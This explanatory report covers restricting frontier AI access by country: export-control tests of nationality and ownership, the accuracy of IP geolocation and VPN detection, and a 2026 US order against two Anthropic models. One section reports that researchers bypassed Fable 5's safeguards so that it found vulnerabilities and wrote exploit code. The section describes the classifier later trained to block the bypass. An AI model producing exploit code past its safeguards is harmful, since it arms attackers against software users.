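# Restricting Access to Frontier AI Models and Compute by Country and IP Address

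## What is being restricted, and what counts as a user's country?

Country-based restrictions on frontier AI limit who can use frontier models according to the country a user belongs to, lives in or connects from. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Governments set some of these restrictions in export law, and AI companies set others in their terms of service. The usual fear is that a hostile state will use such a model for military or intelligence work, or to speed up its own AI development. China is the main target of the American rules.

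Anyone who restricts AI access by country has to know what the rule withholds and what makes a user count as Chinese, Russian or Iranian. "Access to AI" can mean three different things, and the same person can count as Chinese under one test of country and as British, German or Singaporean under others.

### Hosted access, weights and computing power

A company with a frontier model usually keeps it on servers it controls. Under this arrangement, called hosted access, customers send requests through an app, or through a programming interface (an API) that their own software calls, and receive only the answers. The provider can refuse the next request or close the account, but it cannot take back the answers it has already given, which have some value to a rival. In *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), Anthropic, the company behind Claude, said it was tightening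 its rules partly because barred firms could use its models for distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another.

The second thing a rule can withhold is possession of the weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone with a copy can run the model on suitable hardware, alter it and pass it on. The developer can sue a customer who breaks a contract, and a government can prosecute, but neither can recall the file. A country rule for weights therefore has little effect after the first copy leaves. The United States briefly had such a rule. In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls within the US Commerce Department, put the weights of certain advanced unpublished models under control in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. BIS announced four months later that it would not enforce the framework,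 and removed the weights control in November 2026, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

Restrictions can also cover computing power. Training a frontier model takes many thousands of specialised chips, and a company that cannot buy them may be able to rent them. WilmerHale's legal briefing *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes remote access to compute as the use of chips in another company's data centre, typically for rent, while the chips, software and technology stay with their owner. The owner keeps a good deal of control because it can end the rental. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) advises data centres to write bans on prohibited use and resale into their contracts, with rights to audit, suspend and terminate. But a customer who has spent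 three months training a model on rented chips may have copied out the weights before the rental ends, and that copy, like any other, cannot be recalled.

### The vocabulary of export control

The main body of law here is the US Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which BIS administers and which cover goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. A licence is BIS's permission for a transaction that the EAR would otherwise forbid, so a licence requirement is less than a ban, though it can come close to one. According to Katten's lawyers, BIS presumes it will refuse licences for direct sales of advanced chips to China and similar destinations, apart from a limited route for weaker chips.

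Many of the chip rules refer to Country Group D:5, the EAR's list of countries under a US arms embargo. The list had 24 members in November 2026. It includes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, as well as Haiti, Lebanon and Zimbabwe, which few people consider competitors in AI. Macau is part of China but is not on the list, so the rules name it separately.

BIS can also bind one company, without changing the published rules, by sending it an is-informed letter, which notifies the company that it needs a licence for named items or transactions. The Commerce Department sent Anthropic such a letter in June 2026, covering two models and every foreign person in the world. Anthropic could not separate foreigners from Americans at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026).

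A deemed export is a release of controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States. BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* treats it as an export to that foreigner's country, even though nothing crosses a border. (Source code is a program as people write it. The definition excludes object code, the form that machines run.) A parallel section of the EAR covers deemed reexports, which are releases outside the United States to a national of a third country. Both provisions assign a country by who receives the release, not where it happens. It is disputed whether someone who only types questions into a hosted model receives any "technology", and until 2026 BIS's published advice suggested that they do not.

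### One user, eight tests

A user might be a Chinese citizen who lives in London and works for the Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing company. She might connect through a relay in Frankfurt to a hosted model running on chips in Malaysia.

The case is plausible. According to a Financial Times report cited by The Decoder, a growing number of Chinese subsidiaries in Singapore are used to get around controls and acquire US technology. Many firms also route their staff's traffic through a relay for ordinary security reasons.

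The provider's server first receives an IP address, the number that identifies a connection on the internet. The number belongs to a network, which may be an internet provider, an employer or a relay service. *Where are you?* (2025), from APNIC, the registry that hands out internet addresses in the Asia-Pacific region, recalls that a full telephone number used to begin with a prefix for the country or territory. IP addresses have no such prefix. They "were not designed to carry geographic meaning" (Livingood, Pauly and Iyengar, *IP Geolocation Workshop Report*, 2026), and services that map them to places are estimating. A VPN (virtual private network) or proxy relays traffic under its own address, so the London user who connects through one in Germany appears to be in Germany. A provider that practises geoblocking, the refusal of connections that seem to come from certain places, would treat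 her as a visitor from Germany.

Where she is physically located is a separate question, and some laws depend only on that. APNIC gives the example of an Australian law that requires social media companies to know whether a user is in Australia. The location of the user's network is at best a clue to this. The woman in London is in the United Kingdom, but her network's location suggests a different country.

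The London user is a Chinese citizen, but her nationality for export control purposes depends on which rules apply. The EAR go by a person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency. BIS's *Deemed Export FAQs*, which dates from before 2013 but which the agency still posts, gives a similar example: an Indian citizen with permanent residence in the UK counts as British for licensing, even while visiting Germany or the United States. By the same reasoning, the London user would count as Chinese on a temporary work visa and as British once she had permanent residence, without any change of citizenship. American arms-export rules (the ITAR) are stricter. Boston College's *Key Definitions*, a university compliance guide, explains that they treat a release as going to every country in which the person holds or has ever held citizenship, or holds permanent residency. She would therefore still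 count as Chinese under the ITAR after becoming a British citizen.

A person's employer can override all of this. BIS keeps an Entity List of organisations that need a licence to receive American items, and the FAQs compare two Indian nationals who come to work for an American firm. The first used to work for a listed organisation, and BIS looks at his nationality as usual. The second is on sabbatical from one and still employed there, so BIS treats whatever he learns as a transfer to that organisation.

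The two main ways to assign a company to a country are by where it is incorporated and by where its ultimate parent, the company at the top of its chain of ownership, has its headquarters. The London user's employer is a Singapore company by the first test and a Chinese one by the second. Incorporation is easy to look up, but companies can easily choose where to incorporate. American rules on advanced chips have used the parent test since November 2023. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that sending such chips to a company requires a licence if the company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in a D:5 country or Macau, wherever the company itself operates.

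Anthropic uses a similar test for hosted access. It bars organisations controlled from unsupported regions through ownership, including any in which companies headquartered in such regions hold more than 50%, directly or indirectly. The two tests give the same result for a wholly owned subsidiary but could differ for a joint venture in which two Chinese firms hold 30% each. Anthropic's rule bars the venture because their combined stake exceeds 50%, but the venture may have no single parent in China.

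The location of the chips describes the hardware and not the user. A rule against putting advanced chips in China has nothing to say about a machine in Malaysia. (Malaysia has a difficulty of its own, as one of five countries to which chip shipments have generally needed a licence since November 2026.)

Suppose, then, that a rule bars "China" and uses just one of these tests:

| Test | Country for the London user | Barred under a rule against China? | Does her IP address bear on it? |
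| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Where the connection appears to be | Germany | No | Yes, directly |
| Where the person is | United Kingdom | No | Yes, as a clue, and here a misleading one |
| Nationality (citizenship) | China | Yes | No |
| Residence | United Kingdom | No | Weakly, through a pattern of connections over time |
| The EAR's mix: latest citizenship or permanent residency | China, or the UK if she has permanent residence there | Depends on her UK status | No |
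| Employer's place of incorporation | Singapore | No | No |
| Headquarters of the employer's ultimate parent | China | Yes | No |
| Location of the chips | Malaysia | No | No |

Tests based on citizenship or the parent company's headquarters bar her, and the EAR's mixed test may. Her IP address is relevant only to tests that she passes, so a service that screened only IP addresses would admit her even under a rule aimed at her employer. More accurate IP geolocation would not prevent this false admission, because it would only confirm that she is in London.

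An address filter can just as easily make the opposite mistake and block a permitted user. If a British engineer from a British firm spends a week in Shanghai and opens the same model from her hotel, the filter would turn her away. That is a false refusal if the rule concerns ownership, but it is correct if the rule concerns physical presence in China.

Rule-writers often join several tests with an "or", so that failing any one is enough for the rule to apply. A BIS rule in the Federal Register (2026) requires applicants for certain chip licences to list remote users who are in China, Russia or six other places, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in one of them. Joining tests closes gaps but requires more evidence, because each test needs a different kind.

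Whose use it is also matters. The November 2026 rule on renting computing power covers access "to or for" a company from a restricted country, so it still applies when the company goes through a middleman in a permitted country. The same question arises for the London user. If she opens a personal account, the tests applied to her employer may not apply to it, unless she uses it for the company's work.

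### The steps of an access decision

A provider that has to admit or refuse her needs a procedure, and one can set it out in six steps.

1. Settle the rule. The provider identifies what it is granting (hosted access, weights or computing power) and which tests of country apply to that. Skipping this step is how a firm ends up checking IP addresses to enforce an ownership rule.

2. Gather evidence that fits the test. An IP address is some evidence of location. Nationality takes a passport or similar document, and ownership takes company records. The general name for the second sort of work is a know-your-customer (KYC) check, in which a firm establishes who its customer is, who owns it and what it wants the service for. Under the November 2026 rule BIS expects chip exporters to hold records of a foreign data centre's KYC checks, including whether persons from restricted countries own or control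 its customers.

3. Decide. The provider admits the user, refuses her, or allows part of what she asked for. It cannot protect itself by avoiding the facts: "knowledge" in the EAR includes awareness of a high probability, as Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) points out.

4. Have a fallback for evidence that settles nothing. One option is a step-up check, a request for stronger proof. Official practice already contains two different fallbacks. When a foreigner's status is unclear, an exporter can put the question to BIS, which according to BIS's *Deemed exports* looks at family, professional, financial and employment ties to find where the stronger ones lie. When a data centre will not or cannot give enough information about its customers, silence counts against it, and the exporter has to resolve the doubt before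 shipping.

5. Check again later. People move and companies change hands. BIS now treats a data centre's switch from a permitted use to a prohibited one as a fresh transfer that needs its authorisation, even if the chips have not moved. For hosted access a later check can still end in a closed account. For weights it can stop the next delivery and do nothing about the last.

6. Keep a record of the rule, the evidence, the decision and the date. If the London user's employer later changes owners, or if BIS asks why she had an account, the provider can then show which test it applied and what it knew at the time.

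## How can a service tell where a user is?

The London user from the last section reaches the model through a relay in Frankfurt, so at first the provider knows little more than the relay's IP address. Providers usually look up an address's country in a commercial database. Popular ones come from MaxMind, IPinfo, IP2Location and DB-IP. These companies compile their databases from registry records, routing data, files that network operators publish, and measurements of network delay.

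### From address to country

Five regional registries hand out internet addresses in blocks and keep public records of who holds each block. A record usually includes a country, but the holder may use the addresses somewhere else. Records also become outdated. The older kind of address, IPv4, has run out, so companies buy and sell blocks across continents. *Report from the IAB Workshop on IP Address Geolocation* (Iyengar, Livingood and Pauly, 2026), which summarizes what participants said at a December 2025 meeting, says that when a block passes from an internet provider in Asia to one in Europe, some databases still place it in Asia for weeks or months.

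Routing data show which network is using a block of IP addresses now. Networks announce to each other which blocks they can deliver traffic to. If a regional German internet provider announces a block, the block's users are probably in Germany, but an international hosting company could be using its blocks on any continent.

Operators can also state the location themselves, in a file called a geofeed. Each line lists one block, followed by a two-letter country code, region, city and postcode, any of which may be left empty (*Geofeed Adoption and Authentication*, 2025). In *Geoflaw*, Gasser and Beverly (2026) found more than 5,000 geofeeds covering 1.6 million blocks. They tried to download every feed once a week for three months. Each week 12% to 20% of the links failed, and about one in five of the files they downloaded broke the format rules. Feeds contradicted each other about the country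 for only about 1,200 blocks. One block was listed in Sydney in one feed and in Singapore in another, and a garbled line in the first feed probably placed it in Hong Kong as well.

For a country rule, the bigger weakness is that operators write these files about themselves. The standard lets them sign a feed cryptographically, but Gasser and Beverly found none that were signed. Even a signed file could be false, because a signature only proves who published it.

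Measuring delay can narrow down where an IP address is without relying on anyone's records. A machine at a known place times how long the address takes to reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply rules out distant countries.

The database companies combine all this into a lookup table. According to *RIPE Atlas Measurements and Geolocation Providers* (Marques and Gasser, 2026), a company groups neighbouring addresses that share an allocation or a route, and gives each group its best single estimate of location. IPinfo publishes a new table daily and DB-IP monthly. How each company weighs conflicting evidence is a trade secret.

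The provider gets back "Germany" for the London user, perhaps with "Frankfurt" and a label marking the address as a VPN. This is the correct location for the relay. Iyengar and colleagues point out that an IP location can mean where the user is, where the traffic leaves the network, where the equipment stands, or which jurisdiction the network falls under. The geofeed format has no field to specify which of these meanings applies.

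### How often the databases get the country wrong

IP geolocation databases rarely get the country wrong for users on ordinary fixed lines. In *Lost in the Prefix*, Nabi, Bliton and colleagues (2026) compared four databases with 37,302 observations from 175 countries. Some observations came from RIPE Atlas, a network of small measuring devices whose hosts report the devices' locations, and the rest came from speed tests at schools with known coordinates. Each database put fewer than 1% of the observations in the wrong country.

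The databases were much less accurate for cities. The median error was 3 to 16 km on fixed lines, depending on the database, and 179 to 207 km on mobile networks. In Africa, 66% to 72% of estimates were off by more than 100 km, compared with 9% to 20% in Europe. Most of these errors matter little for a rule that applies by country.

There are two reasons to think the 1% figure makes the databases look more accurate than they are. Nabi and colleagues removed every address that appeared at more than one school or device, because it probably belonged to a shared gateway or a VPN. Those addresses cause the most trouble for a country check. Marques and Gasser also note that the Atlas devices' declared positions are public, so a database company could copy them.

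Their own study largely avoids the copying problem. They used 2.6 billion delay measurements between Atlas devices and addresses across the internet, taken in the first half of 2026, to check whether the location each database gave was physically possible. On the last day of the study, the country was possible for 93.6% to 98.7% of IPv4 addresses and 80.7% to 89.0% of IPv6 addresses, the newer and longer kind. A possible country can still be the wrong one, so true accuracy in this sample was probably lower. The sample includes many routers and hosting servers, which may explain much of the gap between these results and those of Nabi and colleagues. Both authors work for IPinfo, whose database ranked first.

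Servers are also hard to locate. Leung and Gasser (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, looked at public test servers whose operators advertise their locations. Three companies' databases named the right country for only 56% to 65% of about 2,750 IPv4 servers, while IPinfo's was right for 95.7%. Leung and Gasser also work for IPinfo, and they used its delay measurements to exclude servers with impossible locations, which might favour its database. But this removed only 56 IPv4 addresses, so it cannot explain a gap of 30 percentage points. On IPv6 servers, IPinfo's accuracy fell to 68.8%.

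An AI provider can therefore expect to locate people using an app at home more reliably than programs calling its API from rented servers. Even correctly locating a server is of limited use, because this gives the country of the data centre, not of the customer renting the server.

Users on mobile networks are hard to locate because operators put many customers behind one public address, and the gateway that holds the address may be in another region. About 70% of the mobile address blocks that Nabi and colleagues could check covered places more than 100 km apart. The resulting location errors mostly stay within one country, but participants at the December workshop described phones near a border that kept appearing to switch countries.

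Satellite links can make a user appear much further from their real location. Starlink has more than 13.6 million users in over 174 countries and territories, and their traffic enters the public internet at a point that Starlink assigns. *StarLoc* (2026) reports a median distance of 540 km between that point and the city in Starlink's own geofeed. Starlink at first routed traffic from users in Zimbabwe through Frankfurt. In the data that Nabi and colleagues used, IP2Location and MaxMind each placed 167 observations from Fiji in the United States, all on satellite links.

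Corporate networks can also make users appear to be in the wrong country. A firm may route all its staff's traffic through one gateway, so employees in several countries share one IP address. The London user may appear to be in Frankfurt only because her employer's gateway is there.

### Recognising VPNs and proxies

If an address belongs to a relay, such as a VPN server, its location is poor evidence of the user's location, even if the database is accurate. Services therefore try to recognise relays, commonly with a list of known addresses. Many commercial VPNs run from data centres, where their servers are fairly easy to find. *Characterizing the VPN Ecosystem in the Wild* (2023) describes building a list of VPN servers by sending out VPN connection requests and keeping the addresses that responded.

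*SNITCH* (Schwartz, Manor and Otung, 2025) quotes an accuracy of 95% to 99% for detection with this kind of prior knowledge, but the sources it cites are companies that sell detection, so the figure should be treated as a vendors' claim. A list also misses any server not yet on it.

Traffic patterns can also reveal a VPN, but mainly to the user's internet provider, which carries the traffic between the user and the relay. An AI provider sees only the traffic that leaves the relay. *OpenVPN is Open to VPN Fingerprinting* (2024) tested detection from the internet provider's position. Eight of the ten leading VPN companies offered a disguised service, and the test flagged all eight.

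A service can look for signals that conflict. The crudest check compares the country of the IP address with the browser's language or clock, but it flags travellers and migrants as readily as people hiding their location. A better check compares how long different messages take to get a reply. *CalcuLatency* (Ramesh, Winter et al., 2024) gives the example of a user in India who reaches an American server through a relay in Canada. The relay answers a test message sent to the visible address in 35 milliseconds, while a message that the user's browser must answer takes 250 milliseconds because it travels all the way to India. Ramesh and colleagues treated any difference above 50 milliseconds as a sign of a distant relay.

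The test wrongly flagged 2 of 210 direct connections (0.95%), and its reported miss rate was 2.9%. But in a trial with volunteers from 37 countries, only 63.9% of the VPN connections exceeded the threshold. The rest were missed mostly because the relay was close to the user. The 63.9% figure is the better guide to how much VPN use such a test would catch in practice.

Some relays ignore test messages. Schwartz and colleagues at Fujitsu instead timed replies from machines near the address's supposed location and compared those times with the user's delay. Across 130,000 connections, accuracy was 89% to 93% in North America, Europe and Oceania, and lower in South America, Africa and parts of Asia. The method could not test more than half of the household addresses because they had no reference machine within 200 km.

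At the middle of three confidence settings, the test detected 93.9% of the VPN connections, and 89.7% of the connections it flagged were VPNs. Its overall accuracy was 89.1%. If these figures all describe the same sample, about two-thirds of the connections were VPNs, and the test wrongly flagged about one in five direct connections. At the same detection and false-alarm rates, about four in five flags would be wrong on a service where only 5% of connections came through VPNs.

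Relays in people's homes are harder to recognise. The companies behind them pay people to share their connections, or pay app developers to build the relay software into weather apps and games, often without the phone's owner realising. *Shining Light into the Tunnel* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes millions of exit points spread over tens of thousands of cities and internet providers. Each address belongs to a household whose members may be using the same AI model, so a service that blocks the address blocks them too.

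Figures from two companies that sell detection suggest that residential proxy networks are large and that ordinary defences do badly against them. IPinfo claims in *Inside the Residential Proxy Underground* that it has seen 44.7 million IPv4 addresses across the brands of a single network since the third quarter of 2025. hCaptcha claims in *Are all residential proxy services criminal organizations?* that popular web firewalls often detect under 10% of the malicious requests in some large campaigns.

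Academic results are better. For *Beyond RTT*, Ali, Yoosuf and colleagues (2026) recorded 15 months of traffic from one household network. They report that a website could recognise 98% of relayed connections while wrongly flagging fewer than 0.2% of direct ones. The direct traffic came from scripts that imitated people browsing, so the false-flag rate among real users could be higher. They also found that older tests based on delay alone caught 99% of relayed connections at first, but only 8% once a relay operator adapted to them.

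Many permitted users connect through VPNs, so a VPN flag does not show that a user is in a barred country. A provider that sees one needs other evidence of the user's location, or a fallback procedure for when there is none.

### Evidence other than the address

The alternatives differ in cost and intrusiveness, and also in which test of country they can answer.

| Evidence | Meaning of "country" it supports | Cost to the service | Privacy it takes |
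| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Payment card | Where the issuing bank is; a clue to residence | Very little if the user pays anyway, but free users have no card on file | Ties the account to a bank customer |
| Phone number | Where an operator issued the number; a clue to residence | About the price of a text message | A lasting identifier that can link accounts across services |
| Device location | Physical presence at that moment | Little, but the user has to agree and the device can misreport | Coordinates, which are far more precise than a country |
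| Identity document | Nationality from a passport; residence from a residence permit | A fee per check, plus staff time for doubtful cases | Name, date of birth, photograph and document number |
| Company registry | Place of incorporation, and sometimes the owners | Small for a simple company, large for a chain of owners in several countries | Little for the employee; the names of any individual owners |

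For the London user, these sources could all be accurate and still point to different countries. A British bank card and phone number and her phone's location all point to the United Kingdom, while her passport points to China. The Singapore registry would show a Singapore company, and perhaps a shareholder in Beijing. Only the registry helps with a rule about ownership, and the provider can use it only if it knows who employs her. Someone who signs up for a personal account with a private email address may never have told the provider who their employer is.

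Device location is the most direct evidence for a rule about physical presence. Browsers and phones can already share it with the user's consent, which an IP lookup doesn't require. But the service then receives coordinates when it needs only a country. Iyengar and colleagues report proposals that would reveal less, including one in which a trusted third party checks the location and issues a certificate that the user's device can present. Workshop participants worried that demand for such signals could lead people to share more precise locations than they do now. None of the proposals would help determine nationality or ownership.

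### What a flag is worth

A provider with millions of users cannot ask all of them for a passport, so it will probably start with a simple check and examine the users it flags more closely. How well this works depends on how many barred users there are.

In a hypothetical example, a service has 1,000,000 sessions, 1% of them from a barred country, and its location check flags 90% of the barred sessions and 2% of the permitted ones. The check flags 9,000 of the 10,000 barred sessions and 19,800 of the 990,000 permitted ones. Only about 31% of the 28,800 flags are correct, because permitted sessions outnumber barred ones 99 to 1.

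Using odds makes it easier to add a second check to this calculation. Before any check, the odds that a session is barred are 1 to 99. A flag is 45 times as likely for a barred session as for a permitted one (90% divided by 2%), so it raises the odds to 45 to 99, a probability of about 31%. If a second check with the same error rates also flags the session, and its mistakes are independent of the first one's, the odds are multiplied by 45 again to 2,025 to 99, a probability of about 95%.

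Now suppose the two checks tend to make the same mistakes. The second check still flags 90% of barred sessions and 2% of permitted ones overall, but it flags 95% of the barred sessions that the first check caught and 60% of the permitted sessions that the first check wrongly flagged. A second flag then multiplies the odds that a session is barred by only about 1.6 (95% divided by 60%).

| When the service flags a session | Barred sessions flagged (of 10,000) | Permitted sessions flagged (of 990,000) | Share of flags that are correct |
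| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One check is positive | 9,000 | 19,800 | 31% |
| Two independent checks are both positive | 8,100 | 396 | 95% |
| Two correlated checks are both positive | 8,550 | 11,880 | 42% |
| Either of two independent checks is positive | 9,900 | 39,204 | 20% |

Requiring two independent flags before refusing a session nearly eliminates wrongful refusals, but the number of barred sessions admitted rises from 1,000 to 1,900. If the service refuses a session on either flag, it admits only 100 barred sessions but wrongly refuses almost 40,000 others.

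Real error rates are less certain than the 2% in the example. The delay test of Ramesh and colleagues wrongly flagged 2 of 210 connections, so its true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1% to 3.4%. On a million direct connections, that would mean between about 1,000 and 34,000 false flags.

Independent evidence is also hard to find. A second geolocation database may have taken its answer from the same geofeed as the first. For 10% of the IPv4 servers that Leung and Gasser examined, every database they tried was more than 20 km off. A company registry doesn't depend on internet routing, so its errors should be close to independent of an IP lookup's, but it records where a company is registered rather than where a user is.

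A person's history can also make signs of location correlated. A Chinese student who has just moved to London may still have a Chinese bank card, phone number and passport. A service that treats these as three independent signs that she is in China is counting her origin three times.

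## When does the law restrict who may use a model or hold its weights?

For a long time, US export law did not require a company that hosted software for the London user to ask where she came from. Sending her a copy of a controlled program was an export, but letting her run it on a server in Virginia generally was not, because the program never left the server.

### Software that stays on the server

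BIS took this position in three advisory opinions, which are written answers to questions from individual companies. In the first, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) considered firms that rent out processing power over the internet. It reasoned that such a firm sends the customer no goods, software or technology, so the service falls outside the EAR. The firm would be exporting if it sent the customer controlled software to install, or unpublished manuals. It is not the exporter of the results the customer computes and takes away, because the customer is the main beneficiary of those. BIS also told the company that it need not find out its customers' nationality.

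The company also asked about computers that had left the United States under a licence exception that barred nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria from using them, even remotely. It argued that in a cloud nobody can tell which machine a particular user is on. BIS agreed and decided that the restriction did not apply where a provider could not tell the machines apart.

According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2013), under the second opinion, from 2011, a cloud provider needs no deemed-export licence for the foreign administrators who maintain its systems, because the provider is not exporting anything.

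The third, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), covers the case closest to a hosted AI model. The agency (BIS) found that no software is exported when customers use a complete program on a server without downloading it, even if the customer is a foreign government and the program contains encryption that would need a licence if sent. DeButts (2014), an export lawyer, wrote that this completed the explanation of how companies could legally sell hosted software abroad. But BIS had added that "there may be export of technology in this context". That reservation matters more for a model that can answer a question with engineering instructions than for a program that sorts a customer's own data.

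Even so, the law still limited who could use hosted services. An American may not knowingly provide a service that directly assists missile work in certain countries, or chemical or biological weapons work anywhere. BIS confirmed in 2009 that this rule applies to cloud services, even though they are not exports. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) also runs sanctions under separate laws, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that its Russia sanctions already cover certain cloud-based services.

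Advisory opinions are also a weak basis for an industry to rely on, because BIS writes each one for a single company based on the facts that company described. BIS warned in 2009 that different facts could bring different obligations. Companies still relied on the opinions, and according to Mayer Brown, all three were on BIS's website as of June 2026.

### A control on weights

The January 2025 framework was the first attempt to control the weights themselves. It added the weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to the list of items that need an export licence, as entry 4E091. Ten thousand chips, each doing 10^15 useful operations a second, would take about 116 days to reach that figure. BIS left out published weights, which anyone could already download.

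A threshold of this kind is easy to apply because a developer knows how much computing power it used before anyone has tested what the model can do. But it measures only the size of the training run, so the control would have applied to a large harmless model but not to a smaller one with a dangerous skill.

Companies would have had to comply from 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, BIS announced that it would not enforce the framework, but the entry stayed in the regulations, unenforced, until BIS removed it in November 2026. Harvard Law Review treats the control as having ended in May 2025 because BIS called the announcement a rescission in its press release.

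The control was therefore dormant when the government acted against Anthropic in June 2026, and it would not have reached ordinary users anyway. Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that customers of a hosted model never receive the weights, so a control on weights affects only the foreign employees who work with them directly.

### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model on 9 June. Fable 5 went on general release with strong safeguards against use for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Officials tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release, one of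 them told Axios (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026).

The is-informed letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Two law firms, HSF Kramer and Spencer Fane, say the company had about 90 minutes to comply, but Anthropic says the order took effect immediately.

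*U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*, a trade-press account reposted by HEAL Security, lists the terms. Anthropic needed a licence to send either model out of the United States, move it between or within foreign countries, or release it to a foreign person in the United States. It could apply for individual licences through BIS's online portal, and it faced criminal and civil penalties if it did not comply. The requirement was to last until BIS sent another letter changing or withdrawing it.

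"Foreign person" here broadly means anyone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful permanent resident of the United States, and any company not incorporated there. The London user was therefore barred as a Chinese citizen, and permanent residence in Britain or a British passport would no longer have helped her. It is less clear whether the order barred an American colleague in London. Anthropic described the order as covering foreign nationals, but the letter also covered sending the model abroad, whoever received it. If answering a prompt from London counts as sending the model there, he also needed a licence.

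Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, since an IP address does not reveal it. Passports would not have settled every case, because permanent residents carry foreign ones and would have needed to show a second document. Nationality was even harder to check when the customer was a business. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) notes that many companies had built the models into internal tools and automated agents. Those requests reach Anthropic from the company's software, and the person behind one could be an employee in any country.

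Because Anthropic could not tell users apart, in 2026 it switched off both models for all customers, including Americans, and left its other models running. In 2009, by contrast, BIS had accepted a provider's inability to tell machines apart as a reason not to apply an access restriction.

Part of the dispute was over how dangerous the Amazon finding was. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that many weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tested, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could write the same exploit demonstration. But David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the bypass made a cyber weapon operable. If Anthropic's comparison is right, this bypass gave users very little that they couldn't get from other models. A later bypass could give them more, and Anthropic thinks someone will probably find one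 that works across a wide range of tasks.

### What came back, and on what terms

Lutnick eased the order for Mythos 5 on 26 June. His second letter lifted the licence requirement for organisations named in an annex, for their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign employees. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that the annex named more than 100 organisations, all American, including major companies and government agencies. The controls on Fable 5 stayed in place. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time".

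The exemption replaced a test of nationality with a test of employer, so a Canadian engineer could use Mythos 5 only if their company was on the list. This was much easier to apply, because Anthropic only had to know which organisation it was serving, and the organisation already knew who its employees were. Choosing which organisations to list was a separate problem. Semafor had earlier reported American concern that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners with close links to China, which reportedly referred to a South Korean telecommunications company.

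Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, 18 days after he imposed it, but the two models became available again to different groups of users.

| Date (2026) | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 9 June | General release | Release to a small group of Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | Licence needed for every foreign person; Anthropic switches it off for everyone | The same |
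| 26 June | No change | No licence needed for listed organisations, their foreign employees or Anthropic's |
| 30 June | Licence requirement withdrawn | Licence requirement withdrawn |
| 1 July | Available worldwide on Anthropic's own services, with other companies' cloud platforms to follow | Available to a set of US organisations; Anthropic still discussing wider access with the government |

Anthropic added a note on 1 July that access to both models "is now restored". Some of those who had Mythos 5 on 9 June cannot have regained it by then, since the post beneath the note describes continuing talks about the other Glasswing partners, American and foreign. These partners no longer needed an exemption from export control, but they still lacked access because Anthropic chose to keep coordinating the release with the government.

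The published conditions include no new check of users. Spencer Fane lists three commitments in Lutnick's letter: to detect and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. None concerns a user's nationality or location. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, according to techpartner.news' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*.

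Anthropic changed its filter by training a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It says the classifier blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. Fable 5 passes blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. The filter also stops more harmless coding requests than before. The government had worried about foreigners misusing the model, but the remedy restricted what any user could get from it.

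HSF Kramer noticed that Anthropic had updated its privacy policy to say it may collect data on citizenship and nationality, presumably to comply with the directive. The change would allow Anthropic to run nationality checks, but it is not evidence that the company does so.

### The two legal grounds

Lutnick's letter relied on a statute, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), and a regulation, § 744.22(b) of the EAR. The statute, part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security. The regulation lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence because of an unacceptable risk that an item will go to military-intelligence users or uses in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela.

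The main objection to the first ground is procedural. Four House members, two from each party, raised it in a letter to Lutnick, which the Office of Rep. Liccardo released as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked whether the department had followed the interagency process and given the public notice that § 4817 requires before it treated the models as an emerging technology and, if not, what authority it had to skip those steps.

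Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, told a House hearing in July that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one. He explained that is-informed letters do not need the sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments that licence applications get (S&P Global, 2026). The statute partly supports him, because it mentions informing a person of a licence requirement as one form that an interim control can take. On its natural reading, however, it allows this for technologies that the government has already identified through the statutory process. Kessler's answer covers how BIS sends a letter, but not how Fable 5 became an identified technology.

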